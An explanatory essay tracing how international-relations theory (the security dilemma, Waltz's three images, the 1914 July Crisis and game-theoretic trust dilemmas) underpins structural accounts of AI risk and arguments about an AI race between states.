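# Security Dilemmas, Crisis Instability and 1914: The International-Relations Ideas Behind Structural Accounts of AI Risk

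## How a railway example from 1914 entered the discussion of AI risk

In writing about artificial intelligence, structural risk is the risk that a technology does harm by changing the situation people are in, even if nobody misuses it and it doesn't malfunction. The term is recent, but the idea is older, and much of it comes from political scientists who study why wars start. They have spent decades asking how states that mainly want to be safe can still end up fighting, and the European war of August 1914 is one of their standard cases.

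Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought this way of thinking into AI policy with *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short essay for Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale. Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford and had earlier studied peace among liberal states, and reputation and honor as motives for war. The essay was partly an appeal to their own profession. They noted that social scientists and historians often spend careers studying bad outcomes that nobody intended, but that few outside economics had looked at AI.

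### The last step in a causal chain

In 2019 most people who wrote about AI risk sorted harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse means somebody does something unethical with AI, such as faking a video of a politician or turning a drone into a self-guiding bomb. An accident means a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain that is often much longer. Remedies then target that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the culprit.

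Their example was the railway. On one prominent reading of 1914, Europe's armies depended on train schedules that interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilize (call up its reservists and send them to the frontier) quickly and completely or not at all. This left little room for a limited, cautious mobilization, even for a government that only wanted to protect itself, and so the railways contributed to both the outbreak and the scale of the war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed.

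Zwetsloot and Dafoe immediately add that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered, and that they offer the case only to illustrate a broader point. This is reasonable, since a technology can change incentives without malfunctioning, whatever happened in 1914. But the example makes their argument more persuasive even with the caveat. If the timetables turn out to have mattered little, the mechanism will still be possible, but it will have lost its best-known example.

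The reading also relies on a disputed view that the war resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. In *July Crisis 1914*, an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the historian Annika Mombauer finds that there is still no consensus on the war's origins. She concludes that leaders in Vienna and Berlin deliberately used the crisis to trigger a war they had long wanted to fight.

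### Five weeks in 1914

The crisis behind the example lasted from the end of June to the first days of August. The dates here come from Mombauer's article and LibreTexts' *July Crisis*, a day-by-day chronology in an open textbook.

- **28 June:** Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo.
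- **5–6 July:** Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia, the so-called blank cheque.
- **7 July:** Ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke a war with Serbia by means of an ultimatum that it could not accept.
- **23 July:** Austria-Hungary delivered the ultimatum and gave Serbia 48 hours to answer.
- **25 July:** Serbia agreed to almost all the demands. Austria-Hungary broke off relations anyway.
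- **26 July:** Russia began a "period preparatory to war", short of general mobilization. Britain proposed a conference, without success.
- **28 July:** Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.
- **30 July:** Tsar Nicholas II authorized the general mobilization of the Russian army for the next day.
- **1 August:** Germany declared war on Russia. Germany and France began general mobilization.
- **2 August:** German troops entered Luxembourg, and Germany sent an ultimatum to Belgium.
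- **3 August:** Germany declared war on France.
- **4 August:** German troops invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

The two sources disagree about Belgium. LibreTexts has the invasion on 3 August; Mombauer has it on 4 August, the date historians generally use.

The meeting of 7 July illustrates the difference between preemptive and preventive attacks, which ordinary speech blurs. A state launches a *preemptive* attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike, and a *preventive* attack because it expects the enemy to be much stronger later. Leopold von Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, told his colleagues at the meeting that the logical course was "to get in advance of our foes" by settling accounts with Serbia in time. Mombauer reads this as an argument for preventive war, made with an ever-stronger Russia in mind as well as Serbia. Germany's leaders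 reasoned similarly. They expected Russia to enlarge its army and improve its railways until Germany could no longer win.

### Structure and agency

Social scientists use the word *agency* for what particular people choose and do, and *structure* for the features of a situation that shape what people do regardless of who they are. (The international-relations theorist Kenneth Waltz used "structure" more narrowly.) Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the two by asking whether the danger would go away if one person behaved differently. People who think in terms of misuse imagine a malicious individual with different motives or no access to the technology, while people who think in terms of accidents imagine a more patient or more competent engineer. People who take a structural view assume that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare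 this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

Sarajevo fits the image closely. After a first attempt on the archduke's life failed, officials changed the route of his motorcade, but apparently nobody told the driver of the leading car. He turned into the wrong street, and as the cars backed out, the archduke's stopped in front of Princip. A better-briefed driver would probably have saved two lives that morning, but on the structural view another spark would have set off the war sooner or later. A historian who stresses the choices made in Vienna and Berlin can object that the test should vary the chancellor or foreign minister instead, because a different one might have prevented the war. The result of the test therefore depends on which person one changes.

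In a case closer to AI, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors', and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. On a strict reading of the test, this death had an individual cause, since the crash would not have happened if the engineers had left the brake on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim, however, concerns the level of risk. Other engineers under the same pressure might well have made the same choice, in that car or another. That is plausible, though a single crash cannot establish it.

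### What AI does to the situation, and what the situation does to AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions, and how that environment changes what people do with AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing the environment comes from nuclear strategy. *Deterrence* means keeping an opponent from attacking by making it expect harm it is not willing to accept. Between nuclear powers, it depends on *second-strike capability*, which means having forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. AI might become so good at combining sensor data that one state could track the missiles, submarines and command systems that another had thought safe. The second state would then have reason to fear losing its forces in a first strike. In a crisis, it would be under pressure to escalate before that happened, even if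 it never wanted a war. This could happen without an AI system firing any weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is. They see similar pressure in cyber operations, where many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and they extend the reasoning beyond security to monopolies, displaced workers and the erosion of privacy.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the Uber crash as an example of influence in the other direction. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve that sort of competitive pressure by imposing the same safety rule on every competitor, but no institution can do this between countries. Students of international politics call this condition *anarchy*, meaning the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them, rather than disorder. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it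 with Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an edge by fighting at machine speed. He knew the accident risk, but one country's caution would not have removed the pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe list questions that analysts can ask about any new technology to spot such effects early. They do not say where the questions come from, but each has a counterpart in the study of war.

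| Question about a technology | Older idea it echoes |
|---|---|
| Does it make defensive and offensive actions overlap? | Distinguishability, a part of the *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to be safer make others less safe |
| Does it create dual-use capabilities that spread easily? | Arms control, which is hardest where states cannot separate military from peaceful uses |
| Does it add uncertainty or misunderstanding? | The *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*: each side considers striking because it fears that the other, fearing the same, will |
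| Does it set private gain against public harm, or safety against performance? | Competition under anarchy, where nobody can hold all rivals to the safer course |
| Does it make competition look winner-take-all? | Preventive war and the *commitment problem*: a state cannot credibly promise not to use power it will have later |

The match is closest in the first row. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the difficulty of telling offense from defense central to his 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". Later writers on AI have drawn on it directly, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites it. The match is looser in the fourth row, since economists have their own term, externality, for private gain that harms the public. Dafoe uses both traditions in *AI Governance*, a later handbook chapter. He analyses governance problems as externalities, then warns that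 rivalry between great powers makes them especially hard to manage. Among others, he cites James Fearon, whose 1995 article asked why states fail to reach bargains that would avoid war.

The essay's remedies reflect this ancestry. If the situation pushes everyone towards risky action, one careful company or country changes little, so the essay ends by calling for norms and institutions that change the behavior of many actors at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that this is difficult. Governments would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw lines, and they would need ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. As encouraging examples, they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

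### From an essay to a standard category

The idea caught on quickly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper from July 2019, already listed structural risks alongside accidents and misuse. By February 2022 the three categories were introductory material. *How could AI governance go wrong?*, a talk to an effective altruism group in Cambridge, illustrated accidents with the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paper clips, misuse with very bad men, and structural risk with nuclear war.

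People also came to attach higher stakes to the idea. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made their case without mentioning *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, describes Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues plan for systems at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they think it plausible that developers will build such systems by 2030. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

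Shah and colleagues count structural risks as one of four areas of risk, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Their definition extends the 2019 test to cover AI systems as well as people. Structural harms arise among several people, organizations or AI systems, and could not have been prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The paper leaves the whole area out of scope because it often calls for new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply. Leaving that work to others is sensible for an engineering paper, but Shah and colleagues also worry about a race to the bottom on safety, in which Google DeepMind is one of the competitors.

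As the term spread, people began to disagree about what it meant. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, only how much incentives contribute to a particular danger and how much changing them would help. A reader objected to their describing the Uber crash as partly an accident, since the engineers must have realized that they were making the car less safe. The reply conceded some of this and added that sorting risks by whether they are "mostly" due to incompetence, malice or incentives now seemed more confusing than useful.

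Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, uses the term even more broadly. He includes the norms of open-source software, the effects of social media algorithms and the gradual handover of human decisions to machines, and argues that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He may be right, but the more broadly the term is used, the less readers learn from hearing that a risk is structural, and the more important it is to specify which incentives act on whom.

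## What "structure" means: Waltz's three images and the AI usage

Political scientists were arguing about what "structure" means long before anyone applied the word to AI, and much of that argument goes back to Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959). Waltz asked why wars keep recurring and sorted other people's answers by where they placed the main cause. What he called *first-image* explanations start from human failings such as pride, greed or short-sightedness. *Second-image* explanations start from the internal character of states, such as whether they are despotic or capitalist. *Third-image* explanations start from the system of states, where anarchy leaves every government to look after itself.

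Waltz first used the term "levels of analysis". His wife persuaded him to change it to "images", because "levels" suggests that one can simply pick whichever suits the subject. An image is a picture of the whole, and Waltz thought the first two were mostly incomplete rather than false.

### One war, three explanations

A first-image account of 1914 explains the war through individuals. It might focus on Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, who had urged war on Serbia for years, or on Kaiser Wilhelm II, who gave Vienna's ambassador the "blank cheque" of German support. The writer A. A. Milne said that ten million men died because Austria-Hungary tried, unsuccessfully, to avenge one archduke. Waltz thought this kind of explanation was misleading, because the immediate causes of many wars are trivial and so seldom explain enough.

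Second-image accounts blame war on certain kinds of state. The American president Woodrow Wilson and the British foreign secretary Sir Edward Grey blamed the character of Germany and its allies, and after the war revisionist historians used the same reasoning against France, Russia, Britain and the United States. Socialists blamed capitalism, and events in 1914 tested their program for preventing war. The Second International, a federation of socialist parties, resolved in 1907 and again in 1910 that workers and their representatives must do all they could to prevent a war. But on 4 August 1914 the German party, the largest of them, voted unanimously in parliament to fund the war, and socialists in the other belligerent countries supported their governments too.

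Waltz spends most of a chapter on this failure. The resolutions had allowed socialists to fight in a defensive war, and in August everyone saw their own war as defensive. French socialists doubted that their German comrades could restrain the German army. German socialists feared that if they did restrain it, Russia would conquer Germany. Most English people thought the invasion of Belgium proved that Germany was the aggressor, while most Germans saw it as an offensive tactic needed for a defensive strategy. The German theorist Karl Kautsky had warned in 1907 that even politically sophisticated people might disagree about who had started a war.

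These parties shared a doctrine and opposed war, yet each had reason to fear what a foreign army would do if it were the only party to hold back. The third image accounts for this fear, which the other two miss. Waltz doesn't treat it as the whole explanation, adding that the French socialists were also patriots and that one has to look at politics inside each country.

### The stag hunt and permissive causes

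Waltz took his model of this predicament from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*. Five men who have only just learned to understand one another meet when all of them are hungry. A fifth of a stag would satisfy each man, so they agree to trap one together. But a hare would also satisfy any one of them, and when a hare comes within reach, one man grabs it, which satisfies his hunger but lets the stag escape.

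Much of the difficulty lies in the hunters' situation, rather than in the selfishness or stupidity of the one who leaves to chase the hare. The philosopher Spinoza traced conflict to defects of reason, and would have said that a man who understood his long-run interest would stay at his post. Waltz answers that a reasonable man also knows his neighbor may go after the hare, which would make his own loyalty useless. Good sense in each hunter is therefore not enough. All five must define their interest in the same way, choose the same method, agree at once about every surprise, and rely completely on one another to stick to the plan.

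Waltz then distinguishes *immediate* from *permissive* causes, a distinction on which much later talk of structure depends. Immediate, or "efficient", causes are the acts and motives that bring about a particular war, and they always belong to individuals or states. A permissive cause is a condition that allows such motives to end in war. Anarchy is one such condition. Wars occur, he writes, "because there is nothing to prevent them". He compares this with bank robbery. Wanting a million dollars doesn't make someone a robber, and some people would never rob a bank however easy it was. But if robbing banks became easier, there would be more robberies, and one can predict this without knowing who the robbers will be.

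Waltz says that the system of states does not directly cause state A to attack state B. Whether A attacks depends on location, size, power, type of government and history. He therefore warns that a reform aimed at one cause of war may make matters worse if the other causes continue. In the 1930s, for example, Hitler became more belligerent as the Western democracies became more inclined to peace.

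Sometimes, though, the immediate cause comes from the permissive one. State A may attack state B because it fears that in ten years it will be too late to cut B down. It may have no other quarrel with B, but it fears a stronger B because nobody could restrain it. Waltz applied this to technology as well: in an age of hydrogen bombs, a state that briefly gained a decisive military advantage might be tempted to strike in order to escape from fear. In this example a weapon causes harm by changing incentives, which is how Zwetsloot and Dafoe described harm from AI sixty years later.

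### What each level of analysis distorts

Two years later the American political scientist J. David Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, turned the question about war into one about method. He asked what scholars gain and lose by studying the international system as a whole or the individual states within it. He compared the two approaches to map projections. A Mercator projection distorts more with distance from the equator and a polar projection distorts more near it, but each is useful for some purposes.

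Scholars who study the whole system can see how coalitions form and dissolve and how long a given distribution of power lasts. But Singer thought they tend to exaggerate the system's effect on states and discount states' effect on the system, and so slide towards determinism. They must also assume that governments think much alike, and they treat each government as a black box. They can then show that a pressure and a response go together, but they can't show that one caused the other until they look inside the government. Scholars who study individual states risk exaggerating the differences between them instead, and easily find virtues in their own country and vices in its current adversary. Singer saw this in American textbooks written after 1945, many of which gave the Soviet Union a great deal of attention.

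Both warnings apply to writing about AI. Anyone who claims that competition *forces* developers to neglect safety is assuming a good deal about how alike they are, and needs evidence from inside the companies. Writers on AI have also never settled on one level. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found structure in career pressures within Uber as well as in relations between great powers. Political scientists did not settle the matter for long either. Onuf (1995), in *Levels*, observed that schemes of levels had multiplied since Singer, so scholars now had to choose a scheme before choosing a level.

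### The definition of 1979 and the chain gang of 1914

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz gave the looser "state system" of his first book an exact definition. A political structure has three parts:

- **Ordering principle:** how the units stand in relation to one another. Within a country it is hierarchy, since some institutions have authority over others. Among states it is anarchy.
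- **Functions of the units:** whether they do different jobs. Courts and armies do, but every state taxes, makes laws and defends itself, so among states this part drops out.
- **Distribution of capabilities:** how power is spread among the units, and above all how many great powers there are.

Since anarchy has persisted and states have gone on doing the same jobs, the distribution of capabilities is the only part of the structure that changes. Waltz argued that a world of two great powers (*bipolar*) is more stable than one of several (*multipolar*), and 1914 was a leading example of the dangers of multipolarity. Germany had one dependable great-power ally, Austria-Hungary. If that empire collapsed, Germany would be alone in the middle of Europe, so when Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow. Russia likewise could not let Germany defeat France. Waltz thought each ally matters less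 to a superpower in a bipolar world. In 1956, for example, the United States could oppose the British and French attack on Egypt without fearing for its own survival.

Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder named this pattern in "Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks" (1990). Allies in a *chain gang* are like prisoners shackled at the ankle, and if one jumps off a cliff the others go over too. The image helps explain why Germany treated a quarrel in the Balkans as a threat to itself. But Germany was not simply dragged along, since it had given Austria-Hungary the blank cheque before the ultimatum to Serbia. Italy was allied with both countries and stayed neutral in 1914.

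Christensen and Snyder tried to explain why Europe's great powers stood by their allies in 1914 but not in the 1930s. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each tried to leave the job of stopping Hitler to the others, which Christensen and Snyder called *buck-passing*. Europe was multipolar in both periods, so the number of great powers can't explain the difference. They argued that governments held different beliefs about warfare. In 1914, governments expected quick, decisive offensives and dared not let an ally fall. After four years of trench warfare, they expected defenders to hold out and thought they could safely wait.

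### Where technology belongs

Waltz's 1979 definition of structure excludes beliefs of this kind and the technology they concern. For him, weapons and railways belong to the units (states), as constitutions and leaders do, and new weapons or railways change structure only if they change the distribution of power. He left such factors out deliberately because he wanted a theory that explained a few large patterns, and he thought that adding every influential factor would produce a description rather than a theory.

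Other scholars thought this definition left out too much. In the 1990s Glenn Snyder (not Jack Snyder, who co-wrote the chain-gang paper) proposed a category of *structural modifiers*, such as military technology and international norms, which act on states throughout the system and alter the effects of structure without being part of it. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) used "structure" more broadly. It distinguished the gross structure of power, the overall distribution that Waltz used, from its *fine-grained* structure: whether conquest is easy, whether moving first pays, how fast power is shifting, and how much conquered resources add to the conqueror's strength. Van Evera thought the fine-grained structure, and above all what governments believe about it, explained far more about war than the gross structure did.

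Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe structure as the "environment and incentives" of a situation. Their usage is closest to Van Evera's, though it also covers companies and labor markets. Waltz's bank example shows how the definitions differ. Robbing the bank becomes easier if the town dismisses its police, and also if the vault gets a thinner door. In 1959 Waltz counted only institutional restraints, such as the police, as social structure, while the AI usage also includes the door.

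Railways illustrate both meanings of "structure". The Russian improvements that worried Germany's leaders would let a larger army reach the frontier sooner. This shifted the distribution of capabilities, so Waltz could call it structural. The interlocking timetables left the continental powers' relative strength much as it was, because all of them relied on such schedules. But on the disputed reading of 1914, the timetables cut the time that any power could safely wait, and they are what the 2019 essay counts as structure.

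Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the 1979 definition. Waltz held that the United States and the Soviet Union were superpowers because of their overall resources and that the bomb had not made the world bipolar. Britain and France later built nuclear weapons without becoming superpowers. By his definition, then, weapons able to destroy a country within hours left the structure unchanged, although he later gave them much of the credit for the absence of war between the superpowers. This was consistent, since he never claimed that structure explains everything. But if nuclear weapons do so much to determine whether great powers fight, his definition omits much that matters to anyone worried about war. Under the incentive definition, the arrival of nuclear weapons was one of the clearest structural changes in history.

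AI could change structure under both definitions. Dafoe calls it a strategic general purpose technology, meaning one that feeds into many other processes and is essential to a country's military and industrial base. He argues that countries that harness such technologies gain relative wealth and power, and that a country almost has to possess the mature versions to be a great power. If he is right, the uneven spread of AI would alter structure in Waltz's sense. An AI system that could find an opponent's hidden missiles would instead alter incentives, possibly without changing the number of great powers.

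The most extreme possibility is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in AI large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Writers on AI dispute whether such a lead is possible. If one state gained it, hierarchy would replace anarchy as the ordering principle, which has not happened since the modern system of states began.

The two definitions also lead to different remedies. If anarchy is the problem, the obvious cure is world government, which Waltz thought logically unassailable but unattainable in practice. He added that people might die trying to unite, or might unite and live a life worse than death. Incentives are easier to change, because governments can alter them through treaties, inspections or forces that are harder to destroy, without ending anarchy.

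### Objections to structural explanation

Europe was as anarchic in 1913 as in 1914, so anarchy can't explain why the war came when it did. Waltz conceded this from the start, writing that Rousseau's analysis explains why war recurs without explaining any given war. That is still a legitimate explanation, just as poor policing can explain a town's robbery rate but not who robbed a particular bank. But one case gives little support to a claim about how often something happens, which is a problem for anyone who cites 1914. According to an essay on the website E-International Relations, Waltz also examined his third image less rigorously than the other two because he favored it.

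Adding the number of great powers, as Waltz did in 1979, helps only a little. Europe had several great powers throughout the century before 1914, yet it went long stretches without a general war. The broader definition of structure does better, because incentives can change from one year to the next. But a historian who knows how a crisis ended can nearly always find some incentive that favored that outcome. To avoid this, historians have to say beforehand which incentives matter and what governments would have done without them.

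Alexander Wendt's objection, in "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992), is that anarchy, the absence of a world authority, does not by itself make states rivals. Two states meeting for the first time would have no reason to assume the worst. They learn to be enemies or friends from how they treat each other, and later mistake what they have learned for a law of politics. He noted elsewhere that a handful of North Korean nuclear weapons worries Americans more than hundreds of British ones. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) he described three cultures of anarchy, in which states regard one another as enemies, as rivals or as friends.

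Realists reply that no government can be sure of another country's intentions, let alone those of its future governments, and that a mistake may be fatal. Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, in 1898, yet in 1914 they went to war on the same side, although the anarchy between them had not changed. Wendt could credit years of settling disputes and learning to trust each other. A follower of Waltz would credit the growth of German power, which gave them a common danger. Both probably mattered, so we can infer little from anarchy alone about how hostile two states will be. If Wendt is even partly right, governments that describe AI as an unavoidable race are helping to create that race.

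Another dispute, the agent–structure debate, is about where structures come from. Wendt argued in 1987, drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, that people's actions sustain structures while structures shape those people, so neither comes first. Waltz had made a similar point in 1959, when he wrote that men make states and states make men.

In the last days of July 1914, ministers had to take the railway timetables as given, but general staffs had drawn them up in peacetime and could have drawn up others. The test in the 2019 essay is whether changing one person's conduct would have achieved much. It might have achieved little with a foreign minister in 1914 but a good deal with a chief of staff ten years earlier. Defenders of structural explanation can accept this, since a constraint that people made still binds those who inherit it in a crisis. But it does affect when a remedy can work.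 Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted governments to begin on norms and institutions for AI in 2019, while conditions were relatively calm, rather than work out how to deliberate once the risks were close.

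## The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* can arise when one state's steps to be safer make others less safe, even though none wants to attack. When a neighbor builds warships and says they are for defense, a government worries about what will happen if it alone holds back. French and German socialists went along with the war in August 1914 partly because each party had the same fear. People who think the United States and China are trapped in an AI race usually rely on the security dilemma, though often without the conditions that political scientists attach to it.

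John Herz, a German-born political scientist who had fled the Nazis to the United States, named the dilemma in "Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma" (1950). He wrote that groups with no authority above them worry about being attacked or dominated, so they acquire power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbors less secure, the neighbors prepare for the worst, and a vicious circle begins. Herz thought the circle would start whether human beings are peaceful or aggressive by nature.

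The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but put more weight on what people fail to imagine. A statesman knows that he means no harm and wants only guarantees of his own safety. He can't feel the fear he inspires in the other side, and he forgets that the other side can't know his intentions. Butterfield thought that two powers, both desperate to avoid a conflict, could produce the greatest war in history this way without any great criminal.

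If Butterfield is right, more imaginative leaders could do a good deal to escape the security dilemma. Herz's version is harder to escape, because even a government that fully understood its rival's fears would not know what the rival's next government might want.

### The spiral and Jervis's four worlds

Robert Jervis analysed the process as a *spiral*. One state arms because it is afraid. Its neighbor takes the weapons as evidence of hostility and arms too, which convinces the first state that it was right to be afraid. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 had some of these features. Britain imported much of its food, so it needed a navy that could control the seas, but such a navy could also cut off German trade. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, said that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory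 would bring the British any nearer to Berlin.

In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used two variables to explain why such fears are severe in some periods and mild in others. The *offense–defense balance* is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Scholars have found it very hard to measure. *Distinguishability* is whether others can tell defensive weapons and preparations from offensive ones. Together, the two variables produce four possible worlds.

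| | Others can tell defense from offense | Others can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense has the advantage** | Very safe. States can protect themselves cheaply without alarming anyone. | A dilemma exists, but it is mild. States that want only security can often find compatible policies. |
| **Offense has the advantage** | No real dilemma, since peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression is tempting. Offensive weapons give some warning. | Very dangerous. States can protect themselves only by acquiring forces that threaten others, and striking early may pay. |

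Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the world in which defense has the advantage but defensive and offensive postures look alike. Fortifications usually made attack difficult, but states also kept mobile armies and guns, which could support an invasion as well as resist one.

The two variables can explain why relations are worse at one time than at another, which anarchy alone can't. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) stresses that anarchy stays the same while the danger of war and the appeal of cooperation vary a great deal. A change in technology can therefore make peaceful states more dangerous to one another without changing what they want.

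### How much trust restraint requires

In a small example of the dilemma, two states each decide whether to race for a new weapon or hold back, and neither can see the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the state deciding.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. But a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, so its choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

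A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will therefore race, since racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and holding back 2.4. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 when both could have had 4, even though neither wanted to exploit the other and each thought the other would probably hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt (after Rousseau's hunters) or a trust dilemma.

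If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* on average. Holding back would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state certain that its rival would hold back would race, because it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the rival does not solve it.

Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to identify conditions that make cooperation more likely, and the example shows some of them. If states can make being raced against less disastrous, worth 1 instead of 0, the trust they need falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The same happens if mutual racing becomes worse, worth 1 instead of 2. But neither change is enough when racing alone is worth 5. In that case, the states must reduce the gain from racing alone or make mutual restraint more valuable.

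States that expect to deal with each other for decades may also be able to sustain cooperation, even in a prisoner's dilemma, because they can punish cheating later. A race for a decisive strategic advantage would weaken this remedy, because the winner would have little reason to fear punishment.

### When the rival wants conquest

Not every arms race is a security dilemma. In "Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias" (1996), Randall Schweller argued that if every state wanted only security and all of them knew it, they would have little to fight about. He thought that the danger in world politics comes from states that want to expand, and that theories built around frightened, peaceful states leave them out. In "The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis" (2009), Shiping Tang applied the term only to cases where neither side has malign intentions, so an arms spiral in which one state means to conquer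 the other isn't a security dilemma.

Herz did not think the security dilemma explained every conflict. He later wrote that Germany's insecurity could hardly explain the Second World War, which he attributed to the ambition of one man or one regime. The Anglo-German naval race is harder to classify. Germany wanted more than safety, since Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz designed its fleet to be strong enough that Britain would make concessions rather than risk fighting it, but a British blockade was also a real danger to Germany.

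The distinction matters because the two cases call for nearly opposite policies. A state in a spiral should reassure its rival, since threats make the rival more afraid. But if the rival wants conquest, reassurance may convince it that it can attack safely. Glaser has defended Jervis against criticism like Schweller's by arguing that governments seldom know which sort of rival they face, and that this doubt is enough to make peaceful states compete.

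In the example, a security-seeking state gets 3 from racing alone and a would-be conqueror gets 5, but both will say they want peace. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that a security-seeker can prove it is sincere through costly signals, which are gestures that a trustworthy state would be willing to make and an untrustworthy one would not.

A gesture can show that a state seeks only security if making it is worthwhile for a security-seeker but not for a conqueror. Suppose that without a signal both states will race and each get a payoff of 2. A security-seeker that wins its rival's trust gets 4, so it gains 2. A conqueror that wins the same trust can exploit it and get 5, so it gains 3. The conqueror would therefore accept a larger loss to win trust, and a gesture that imposes the same loss on both can't separate them. To do so, the gesture must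 lose a security-seeker less than 2 and a conqueror more than 3.

Soviet policy in the late 1980s is Kydd's main example of successful reassurance. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. This would have been a much greater sacrifice for a government planning to invade Western Europe than for one that wanted only to defend Soviet territory. Such moves gradually reassured Western governments in a way that decades of Soviet talk about peace had not.

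### Three models of a race to superintelligence

Applying this to AI requires an estimate of what a state gains by racing alone, and writers on superintelligence disagree sharply about that. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions behind calls for an American race. It assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and that states understand this and care above all about survival.

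They then argue that, on these assumptions, even a lone racer does badly. Rivals that expected to be at its mercy might attack its project before it was finished. Gaining an advantage over every other military and AI system would probably require very fast progress, which would leave little time to learn to control its own system. And the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies, which weakens the case for racing to protect democracy.

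Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. But their text describes a trust dilemma, which requires the 2 to go to the racer. With the payoffs assigned that way, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a 1/9 chance of doing the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that monitoring could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

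A threshold of 11% is very low, and another example of theirs gives a much higher one. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the Americans as losing control, racing is the safer choice. Restraint would be safer only if the chance of a Chinese project were below 10%, so the Americans would need at least 90% trust. The threshold is higher because this example leaves out war and the concentration of power at home. Their case for cooperation therefore depends on how large those dangers are and on how confident a government is that it can control what it builds. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

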